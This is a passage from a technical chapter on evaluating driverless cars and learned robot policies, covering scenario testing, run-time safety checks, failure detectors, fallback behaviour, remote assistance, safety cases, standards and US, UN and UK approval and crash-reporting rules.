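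Later work from the same group is more cautious about importance sampling in general. Liu and Feng say in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that variance can make it severely inefficient in complex scenes, and that this limits many existing methods to short stretches of road with few moving objects. The group has since turned to assessing vehicles before large-scale deployment, in a 2025 paper and a two-part successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026). An independent team would have to repeat the 2023 comparison with a different policy and traffic model to show how far the speed-up generalizes.

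### CCTest and the CARLA Leaderboard

The choice of scenarios can change which system looks safe, even when every test is closed-loop. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested four research systems in CARLA using two methods.

The CARLA Leaderboard uses long routes with 100 to 200 other vehicles and adds incidents such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Its driving score, like the one Tao and colleagues used, multiplies route completion by penalties such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light.

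CCTest, the researchers' method, uses short scenes with two or three vehicles and includes only those in which a safe response exists. To identify these scenes, the team first measured how quickly each system brakes and accelerates. For example, a car that needs 4 seconds to clear a junction can cross safely ahead of another approaching at 6 metres a second only if the approaching car is at least 24 metres away. CCTest concentrates on distances near that value, where the right decision changes from waiting to going. The team ran each test five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same scene.

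| System | Leaderboard score (Longest6 routes) | Collisions it caused in ordinary traffic, all routes | Some faults in the CCTest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 | 14 | Crashes when merging and changing lanes |
| Transfuser | 51.2 | 37 | Never changes lanes; sometimes leaves the road when merging |
| LMDrive | 19.5 | 14 | Never changes lanes; turns right when its route goes straight on |
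| MILE | 19.3 | 14 | Never changes lanes; fails to give way at junctions |

The tested systems caused 79 collisions in ordinary traffic. Transfuser caused nearly half of them but still came second on the Leaderboard. LMDrive caused 14, which understates how often it crashed for the distance it drove, because it completed only 24% of the Longest6 distance. The surrounding traffic caused another 25 collisions, but the Leaderboard penalised the tested systems for those too.

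The Leaderboard also missed failures that CCTest found easily. It recorded no merging collisions for InterFuser. In CCTest, InterFuser approached a merge at 4 metres a second while another car, also driven by InterFuser, was 7.5 metres from the merge point. With at least 40 metres of clear road ahead, the two cars collided in 64 of 65 runs. When the other car was 10 metres away, InterFuser merged safely every time, and at 5 metres it waited in 62 of 65 runs. The failure is confined to a range of distances only a few metres wide, so random traffic seldom produces it, and a grid that tested only 5 and 10 metres would almost have missed it too.

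CCTest also missed a serious fault in InterFuser and MILE, which both drove through a steady red light when the team tried one. In CCTest's traffic-light scenes, the light turns yellow as the car arrives, and both agents usually drove through safely, which looked like good judgement. The Leaderboard had picked up the fault, recording up to 1.71 red-light violations per kilometre for MILE.

These systems don't represent current commercial cars well. Their top speeds were between 4 and 6.5 metres a second (9 to 15 miles an hour), and according to the study, such low speeds can hide faults. The disagreement between the two methods matters more than the systems' scores. Developers need both methods because long routes are better at revealing recurring mistakes in ordinary driving, while calculated scenes are better at revealing bad decisions in tight situations.

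### Coverage and the unforeseen

*Coverage* is the share of a list that the tests include. The list might contain the conditions in the operating domain, the values of each parameter, or every pair of values. Pairs are attractive because they need few runs. A few dozen well-chosen runs of the cone scenario can include every pair, such as a wet road with a worker stepping out. But the starting speed, viewing distance and gap have 125 possible combinations, so 40 runs can include at most 40 of them. If a failure depends on one of these combinations, the runs have roughly a two-in-three chance or more of missing it.

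Running all 324,000 combinations would test only situations that the listed parameters can describe. It would miss a lane closed by flares, a fire hose across the road or a worker waving cars towards the cones. Passing every run would not put an upper limit on the failure rate either, because the zero-failure bound assumes that engineers draw the runs at random from real traffic.

Defenders of scenario testing agree that no list of scenarios is complete, but point out that engineers can keep adding to it. If a car meets a fire hose, for example, engineers can add fire hoses to the scenarios and test every later version on them. Engineers can also use recordings to estimate how often cars will meet something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new type is about equal to the number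 of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a fleet has passed 10,000 roadworks and 40 layouts have appeared only once, the chance that the next roadworks will have a new layout is about 0.4%. This estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new layouts will be, and it depends on the software detecting that a layout is new.

The reply works well for surprises that are fairly common and usually harmless. For rare and deadly ones, it depends on the size of the fleet, and the first car to encounter one will not have been tested on it. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, so they would encounter a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles about twice a year. Over the 3.1 million driverless miles that Tesla had reported by October 2026, the chance of encountering it at least once was about 3%.

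## Checking actions while the machine runs

However carefully developers choose their scenarios, a policy will eventually meet one that nobody tested. Many machines therefore have a run-time check between the policy and the actuators, such as Waymo's test of each planned path. In Or's list, such a check can allow a proposed action, change it, block it, switch to a fallback, or ask a person.

The check can be much simpler than the policy because it doesn't have to find a good action. Working out how to merge past roadworks may take a large network, but a short geometric calculation can show that a proposed path runs through a cone.

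### Limits on force, speed and distance

A check on a robot arm can limit how hard it pushes, how fast it moves and how close it comes to people. These limits are connected. Suppose the moving part of an arm has mass $m$ and hits somebody's shoulder at speed $v$. If the shoulder gives way like a spring of stiffness $k$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

With $m = 4$ kilograms and $k = 40{,}000$ newtons per metre, the force is 400 newtons at 1 metre per second, about the weight of a 40-kilogram child, and 100 newtons at 25 centimetres per second. A developer who wants to limit the force to 100 newtons or less has to cap the speed at 25 centimetres per second wherever the arm could hit someone.

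That would be needlessly slow in an empty room, so the speed limit can depend on the distance $D$ to the nearest person. One rule, a simple case of what engineers call a *control barrier function*, allows the arm to approach no faster than

$$v \le \alpha\,(D - D_{\min})$$

With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a minimum distance of 30 centimetres, the arm may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1.3 metres away, up to 40 centimetres per second at half a metre, and not at all at 30 centimetres. If the policy outputs a faster approach, the check substitutes the closest action that satisfies the limits. If the person reaches towards the arm, the arm must back away.

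### A stopping-distance check

For a car, the most basic check is whether it could stop in the clear road ahead. The sum is the same as for the warehouse robot. With speed $v$, reaction time $\tau$, braking $a$ and margin $m$, the car needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres a second with 20 metres of clear road, and the policy proposes speeding up to 15. With $\tau = 0.3$ seconds, $a = 6$ metres per second squared and a 2-metre margin, the car would need

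$$15 \times 0.3 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} + 2 = 25.25 \text{ m}$$

The check rejects the proposal. By the formula, a speed of 13 metres a second needs exactly 20 metres, so the check can allow that speed instead. If the measured gap could be wrong by 3 metres, the check should use 17 metres. The limit is then 11.7 metres a second, and the car has to slow down slightly.

Like any check that relies on the policy's object list, this one fails if the perception software misses an object. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead but the nearest object on the list is a van 60 metres away, the check compares 25.25 metres with 60 and lets the car speed up towards her.

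A check that shares the policy's inputs is therefore much weaker than its error rate suggests. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action once every 10,000 miles and the check misses one dangerous action in 100. If their errors were independent, one would get through every million miles. But if half of the dangerous actions come from objects that the shared perception software missed, the check will miss those actions too, and one will get through about every 20,000 miles, 50 times as often.

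The model that generates Waymo's paths also generates "signals for trajectory validation", though Waymo calls its validation layer separate. In its description, Waymo does not specify whether the layer also receives sensor data that bypasses the model.

Engineers can make a check more independent by giving it its own sensor, such as a radar that triggers the brakes for anything solid close ahead, whether or not the software can identify it. This causes more false alarms, for example from metal signs. Engineers can also treat road as clear only if a sensor has recently confirmed that it is, so an unidentified shape still counts as an obstacle. Force sensors in a robot arm's joints can detect contact without a camera, but they can limit the harm only after the arm has touched someone.

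### Detecting unfamiliar input and failing tasks

A robot can stay within all its limits while repeatedly failing to pick up a cup. Detecting that the policy cannot handle the situation requires a different kind of check.

One approach measures *disagreement*, the spread among the outputs of several networks trained on the same data, or among several actions drawn from one policy. If five networks return steering angles between 1 and 2 degrees, the situation is probably familiar, while a range from −8 to 6 suggests that their outputs are unreliable. But a wide spread can also mean that there are two safe actions, such as passing a vase on the left or on the right. *Sentinel*, a detector in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), instead measures how much the policy's range of actions changes over time. A robot that keeps switching between left and right has a problem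 even if both sides are safe.

Another approach measures the *distance from the training data*. If $z$ is the list of features that the encoder computes from the current picture, $\mu$ is its average over the training data, and $\Sigma$ records how the features vary together, one common measure is

$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

For a single feature with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, a value of 70 has a distance of 4. This distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, but not how dangerous it is. A new tablecloth may be far from the training data and harmless, and a slippery wet cup may look exactly like a dry one.

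A *learned failure predictor* is trained on runs that went wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a small network that reads the policy's internal features before the robot acts and returns the probability that the robot is already failing. People label the moments when a robot is no longer making meaningful progress, which takes more work than labelling a whole run as a success or failure. Such a network may not detect failures unlike those it trained on.

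No single signal detects every failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two that need little compute: one works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, and the other when it keeps retrying the same action. Sentinel similarly adds a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. But if any one detector can raise the alarm, their false alarms may add up.

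### How much warning a robot gives

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests FIPER, a detector that scores how unfamiliar a robot's observations are and how uncertain its generated actions are. FIPER predicts a failure only when both scores pass their thresholds, and it predicted 91% of failures. A version that needed only one high score warned earlier but raised many more false alarms. The team recommends that version where a failure could hurt people or damage expensive equipment.

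FIPER sets its thresholds using *conformal prediction*, which limits false alarms. Suppose engineers record 39 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the second-highest of these 39 values. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 40 gaps below, between and above the recorded values. Two of those gaps are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This guarantee doesn't hold in new conditions, which are the conditions the detector is meant for.

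There is little time to warn of a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that, on a real robot, failures that left an object out of place came after 4.9 seconds on average, and failed placements or insertions after 8.3 seconds. Those averages are the most warning an alarm could give in a typical case. The study counts an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment of failure. Its measure of early detection also averages over false-alarm rates of up to 40%, which is far too high for most uses outside a laboratory.

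Whether to act on an alarm depends on how often the policy fails, because a larger share of alarms are false when failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 91% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. If the policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, there are 91 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If the policy improves and fails in only 10, there are about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

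In a large fleet, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Waymo runs half a million trips a week, or about 71,000 a day. False alarms on 5% of trips would mean 3,600 a day. If each took one person two minutes to resolve, five people would have to be on duty at all times. Reducing the total to ten a day would require a rate of one in 7,100 trips. A check that ran ten times a second on 15-minute trips would test 640 million actions a day, and a false alarm on just one in a million would stop or slow cars 640 times a day.

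### Fallback has hazards of its own

When a check rejects an action, the machine still has to do something, and stopping isn't always safe. An arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. A gripper should open if it has closed on somebody's hand, but stay shut if it is carrying a pan of hot oil.

Cruise (2024), the robotaxi company owned largely by General Motors, had five levels of response to faults in its cars. The last column of this table is not part of Cruise's list.

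| Fault | Cruise's response | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Keep working until the end of the shift | The fault gets worse |
| Tolerable, in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair | A further fault on the way |
| Reduced performance | Pull over at the side of the road | Moving with faulty information |
| Partial loss of self-driving | Slow gradually while steering out of junctions and other risky places | Still moving when it should have stopped |
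| Total loss of self-driving | Stop quickly in the lane | Being hit from behind, or blocking an ambulance |

Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm, reconstructed what happened next for an investigation report that Cruise commissioned and filed with the state regulator. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles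 an hour.

The car's software had wrongly recorded a side impact because it located the impact using tracking data from just before contact, when the lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg. A side impact called for pulling over, whereas a frontal one would have called for an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error led the software to treat the position as unsuitable for stopping.

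The choice of fallback had the same weakness as the stopping-distance check, because it depended on tracking data that no longer included the pedestrian. A check on different data stopped the car. It detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and put the car into a faulty state. Nobody had designed that check to find a person under the car, but Koopman notes that without it, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

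It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concludes in its summary that the car might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing figures from the body of the same report, argues that it could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 6.6 metres ahead, and the car was travelling at 8.2 metres a second. With a quarter-second delay and no margin, the stopping formula gives a required deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared. That is close to the limit for a dry road, so Koopman's claim is plausible but leaves almost no room for error.

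The dragging would have been much easier to prevent. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait for remote staff before moving. He suspects Cruise had designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because people had complained about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic.

### What remote staff can do

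When a Waymo car's software is uncertain, it sends a request to remote staff and can use or reject their answer. The staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, which cites a company blog post, the person responding sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect. Some American staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had happened only in training.

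Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 15 metres a second, a car travels 3.75 metres while its request reaches staff abroad and another 3.75 metres while the reply returns. The time the person takes to decide matters far more, because the car travels another 75 metres if they need five seconds. Remote advice can't replace emergency braking, and a car that asks for advice needs somewhere safe to wait.

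Companies set their own limits on delay, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo told the senator, Ed Markey, that it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works as long as the requests are spread out. Suppose $N$ cars each drive for $T$ minutes between requests, and the staff can answer $C$ requests a minute. If $N/T$ is greater than $C$, a queue forms, and the wait settles at roughly

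$$W \approx \frac{N}{C} - T$$

If 20 people each take 30 seconds per request, $C$ is 40 requests a minute. If 800 cars each send a request after every 10 minutes of driving, the wait is 10 minutes, so half the cars are standing still at any moment. If each car sent a request after every 25 minutes of driving, there would be only 32 requests a minute and hardly any queue.

### The San Francisco power outage

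On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

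The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the car later continued by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because cancelling rides doesn't clear cars from the road. The agency cautions that it can't use its records to separate the effect of the cars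 from that of the outage, and that its busy staff probably missed many incidents.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. It was reasonable for each car to wait, but hundreds of cars depended on the same group of people. The outage also hit mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote help needs a connection. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, says some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who handle each car separately may be unable to clear the jam.

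Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. By the queue formula, this should help a lot, but it removes a human check from junctions where the lights are out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if those crossings were all independent and made without human help, 7,000 crossings without a collision would only show that the risk per crossing was below about one in 2,300.

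## Deciding whether to release

By this point a company has test results, simulations and run-time checks, and somebody has to judge whether together they are enough to justify releasing the agent. A safety case sets out that judgement so that others can look for its weak points.

### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a company wants its cars to drive past roadworks on city streets with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, in rain but not in snow. One hazard is hitting a worker inside a closed lane. The company claims that its cars will do this no more than once in 50,000 passes. Hitting a worker who steps into the open lane is a different hazard and needs its own case.

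The company argues that a car can reach the worker only if the policy proposes a path into the closed lane and the run-time check, which has its own radar, fails to stop the car. To be cautious, it assumes that every car that enters the lane hits somebody.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy proposes a path into the lane on at most 1 pass in 1,000 | 3,000 road passes with a test driver and no such path | The fleet will meet similar roadworks | Four such paths in 1,000 passes |
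| The check lets through at most 1 in 100 of those paths | 300 simulated passes in which the policy steered into the lane and the check stopped the car | The simulator includes whatever misleads the policy and the check | One path let through in the first 2,500 passes |
| The simulated radar behaves like the real one | 60 of the same passes staged on a track with a dummy, with the same results | The dummy reflects radar as a person does | A track run in which the check misses the dummy |

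By the $3/n$ rule for trials without a failure, the limit for both steps together is

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000} \times \frac{3}{300} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is half the rate in the claim. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The claim depends on the simulator, because if the company counted only the 60 track runs as evidence for the check, the second limit would be 5% and the result 1 in 20,000, which is higher than the claim allows.

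Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the 300 simulated errors resemble the policy's real ones. Plastic barriers in place of cones, for example, might be unfamiliar to the policy and almost invisible to radar. If a fraction $c$ of the policy's real errors have a cause that defeats the check as well and is missing from the simulator, the claim fails when

$$0.001\,\big[c + (1-c) \times 0.01\big] > 0.00002 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 0.01$$

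One such error in a hundred would use up the whole margin. The road evidence has a similar weakness. If the 3,000 passes covered only 100 different layouts, and the policy always makes errors on some of them, the first limit would be 3% and the overall result would be 1 in 3,300.

The company has to choose which observations would defeat its argument before release, when it has less reason to explain them away. If the claim is true, there is only a 5% chance that the check will let a bad path through in the first 2,500 passes. If the first step of the argument is true, there is a 2% chance of four or more bad paths in 1,000 passes.

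Evidence against the case can also come from outside the company. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A developer whose cars had done this would have to change the first step of the case, even if the 3,000 test passes went perfectly.

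Retraining also weakens the safety case, because only the old policy has passed the road tests. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) want software that re-evaluates a safety case whenever the evidence changes, but they report that engineers have no standard structure for safety cases. Some engineers treat a safety case as a model for computers to analyse, and others treat it mainly as a document for people to read.

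### What the standards require

Four standards cover different parts of this problem for cars. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three, and the American safety organisation UL publishes the fourth.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers | Example in the closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | The steering computer crashes beside the cones |
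| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards when everything works as designed | The policy doesn't recognise a cone on its side |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training data has too few closed lanes at night |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case for the whole system | Nobody has considered plastic barriers |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. A driverless car has nobody to prevent it, which raises the grade. For the highest grade, the standard suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. If a pass takes 20 seconds, that is one failure in 18 billion passes. The safety case above offers only weak support for a rate of one failure in 100,000 passes for the policy and the check, so random hardware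 failures are a tiny part of the risk in this example.

A policy that steers into the cones because of how it was trained hasn't developed a fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers that case. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the known hazardous situations, and argue that few unknown ones remain, but it leaves them to justify what number is acceptable. Troubitsyna and colleagues call the standard "notoriously ambiguous" on machine learning.

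ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the learned component, such as specifying what the training data must contain, checking that it does, and monitoring the component in use. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) But no score for a network can establish that the car is safe. Troubitsyna and colleagues consider a "safety metric" for machine learning a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. A network that misses one cone in 50 may be acceptable in a car that slows for any cone, but dangerous in a car that needs to recognise a whole row of them.

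UL 4600 requires a safety case, lists in detail what the case must address, and calls for measurements that would show during operation if an assumption is wrong. It sets no pass mark for driving. A company can follow the standard and still make a poor argument for safety, so independent assessment is very important.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 applies to the company that makes the arm, and Part 2 to the company that installs it with its gripper, sensors and fences. This division is useful because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife. The standard relies heavily on limits on speed, force and distance, which can protect a person whatever action the policy outputs.

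### Who gives permission

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not inspect it first. The law forbids a company to issue the certificate if it has reason to know, using reasonable care, that the certificate is false or misleading (Centrum.cz, *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*, 2026).

Tesla used this procedure for the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and began commercial rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the car. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal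 safety probe* reports that 45 Cybercabs were registered in Texas at the launch.

A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. One concerns the brakes, because the federal standard requires a foot control and the Cybercab has none. Another is whether Tesla fitted a wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. Tesla met the 30 October deadline but asked NHTSA to keep its response confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that the only substantial document still public is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, and that NHTSA has not found the car in breach of any standard.

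Even complete answers would reveal little about how well the Cybercab drives. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, and none tests whether a car stays out of a closed lane. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect, but by then the cars are on the road. Some states also require their own permits.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose cars also lack a steering wheel, instead applied for an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA excused it from parts of eight standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a condition that lets NHTSA authorise operations in steps as the technology matures. This gives the agency a say over where and how the cars drive, which it did not have before the Cybercab's launch.

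European countries require vehicles to be approved before sale. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the set for countries with an approval system as UN Regulation 185. The other set is a global technical regulation, which takes effect in each country, including the United States, only through that country's own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

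Under the UN rules, manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety, evidence that their simulators are credible, and monitoring after release. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules would probably enter into force about a month after adoption. In November 2026, EU rules still capped registrations at 1,500 driverless cars a year for each model, according to *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (Soha, 2026).

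Britain also plans to approve vehicles before their release. Its Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of the system is unfinished. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the parts providing a legal basis for automated taxi and bus services have taken effect. The government will use a statement of safety principles to decide which cars to authorise, and it consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026. The standard is a careful and competent human driver, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) point out that, as of June, Britain had not listed any vehicle as automated under its earlier law of 2018.

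The UN rules rely more on an auditor's view of the safety case than on fixed tests. NHTSA wants more definite requirements. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that a manufacturer should know "with certainty" whether its car meets the requirements. The agency hopes to finish standards for driving behaviour before President Trump's term ends. Fixed tests are fairer to manufacturers and harder to dispute, but they can miss a failure like InterFuser's, which happened only when another car was within a narrow range of distances from a merge. An auditor who is skilled and independent enough can ask about distances that nobody tested. Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case and then running tests that the company hasn't seen.

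### When a better average isn't enough

Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that injuring fewer people than human drivers on average isn't enough to justify releasing an automated car. Twenty years of careful driving doesn't excuse a human driver who drives through cones and hits a worker. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed that an automated driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible if it drives negligently.

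He also objects to moving risk from one group to another. The fleet in the earlier example had 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but was far more likely to hit a road worker. Road workers may never ride in the cars, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the added risk.

Supporters of early release reply that delay also costs lives, as in the RAND model that Waymo cites. At the injury-crash rates in the earlier example, 3.77 per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for the cars, replacing 50 million miles of human driving prevents 155 injury crashes. That is roughly the distance Waymo covers in a quarter. The real benefit is smaller, because cars that drive empty to their next passenger don't replace anyone's journey. If half the miles are empty, the benefit is

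$$25 \times 3.77 - 50 \times 0.67 \approx 61 \text{ crashes}$$

Suppose the fleet has a fault that makes it hit ten road workers a quarter, on top of its usual crashes. Stopping every car for three months to fix it would prevent those ten crashes but allow about 61 others, so the reply is right that a complete stop does more harm. But if the company could avoid roadworks by giving up 5% of its trips, it would allow only about three of those 61 crashes and still protect the workers.

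So the argument about delay is a strong argument against waiting until nobody can doubt that the cars are safe, but it does little to excuse a company that knows about a particular fault and could keep its cars out of situations where it occurs. The "careful and competent driver" standard in the British and UN rules partly answers Koopman's objection, because such a driver stays out of closed lanes however safe the cars are on average.

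### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a company start with the conditions for which its evidence is strongest. A plan for the closed-lane hazard might look like this:

| Stage | Conditions | Criterion for moving on | Criterion for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | One district, by day and night, in dry weather and rain | 3,000 passes with no path into a closed lane | Any such path: fix the fault and restart the count |
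| No driver, small area | 50 cars, dry daylight, up to 30 miles an hour | 2,500 passes with no path let through by the check | One path let through, or four blocked in 1,000 passes: bring back the test driver |
| Wider conditions | Night, then rain, then faster roads | 2,500 more passes in each new condition | The same events: withdraw from the new condition |
| Expansion | More cars, then a second city | Local roadworks resemble those already tested | An unfamiliar layout: avoid it until it has been through testing |

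Test drivers make the first stage safer but harder to score, because a good driver takes over before the car reaches the cones. Engineers have to replay each takeover in the simulator to estimate where the car would have gone. If they count only the paths that drivers didn't interrupt, they will miss the most dangerous ones.

Small fleets limit the harm from faults that the tests missed. Suppose each car makes two passes a day, and a fault sends it into the closed lane once in 1,000 passes. This would happen about once in ten days with 50 cars, but about six times on the first day with 3,000.

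But a small fleet can't confirm a demanding claim. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, five times the claimed rate, 2,500 passes have only a 22% chance of revealing it. The company needs to keep counting as it expands and compare the running total with the claim, because completing one stage doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

Removing the driver also creates hazards that supervised tests barely cover. A test driver can move a stopped car out of a fire engine's way. Without a driver, emergency crews aren't "bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", as Morrison told Stillman. The second stage therefore needs rehearsals with fire crews and remote staff as well as a count of passed tests.

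Withdrawing a release should be an ordinary part of the plan, as it was when Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026. A company that has never practised withdrawing from one kind of road may find that its only quick option is to stop its whole service.

### What companies have to report

Outsiders learn about problems after release mainly from crash reports, which NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

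| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

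The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even from a newspaper or an unproven complaint. Fines for late, incomplete or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million. A company fined the full amount for one violation a day would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap.

The reports don't include mileage or fleet size, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the description of what happened. Someone checking the closed-lane case would want all three. In November 2026 the data listed eight Cybercab crashes, according to Soha. Four involved driverless cars moving at under 5 miles an hour and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one of them moving at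 53 miles an hour. Tesla withheld the descriptions of those four.

Some crashes involving driver-assistance systems may be missing from the data. Most cars with these systems are privately owned, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may never learn of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may therefore report more crashes than another, even if its cars are just as safe. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 changes to the order for dropping some reports while doing little about under-reporting.

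NHTSA rejected requests for broader reports in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies, and notes that it can demand mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

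That leaves out the most useful warning for the closed-lane case. If a car drives between the cones, passes half a metre from a worker and leaves the lane without touching anything, the order doesn't require a report, so the company's own logs may be the only record that its claim has failed.

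## Finding failures after release and training on them

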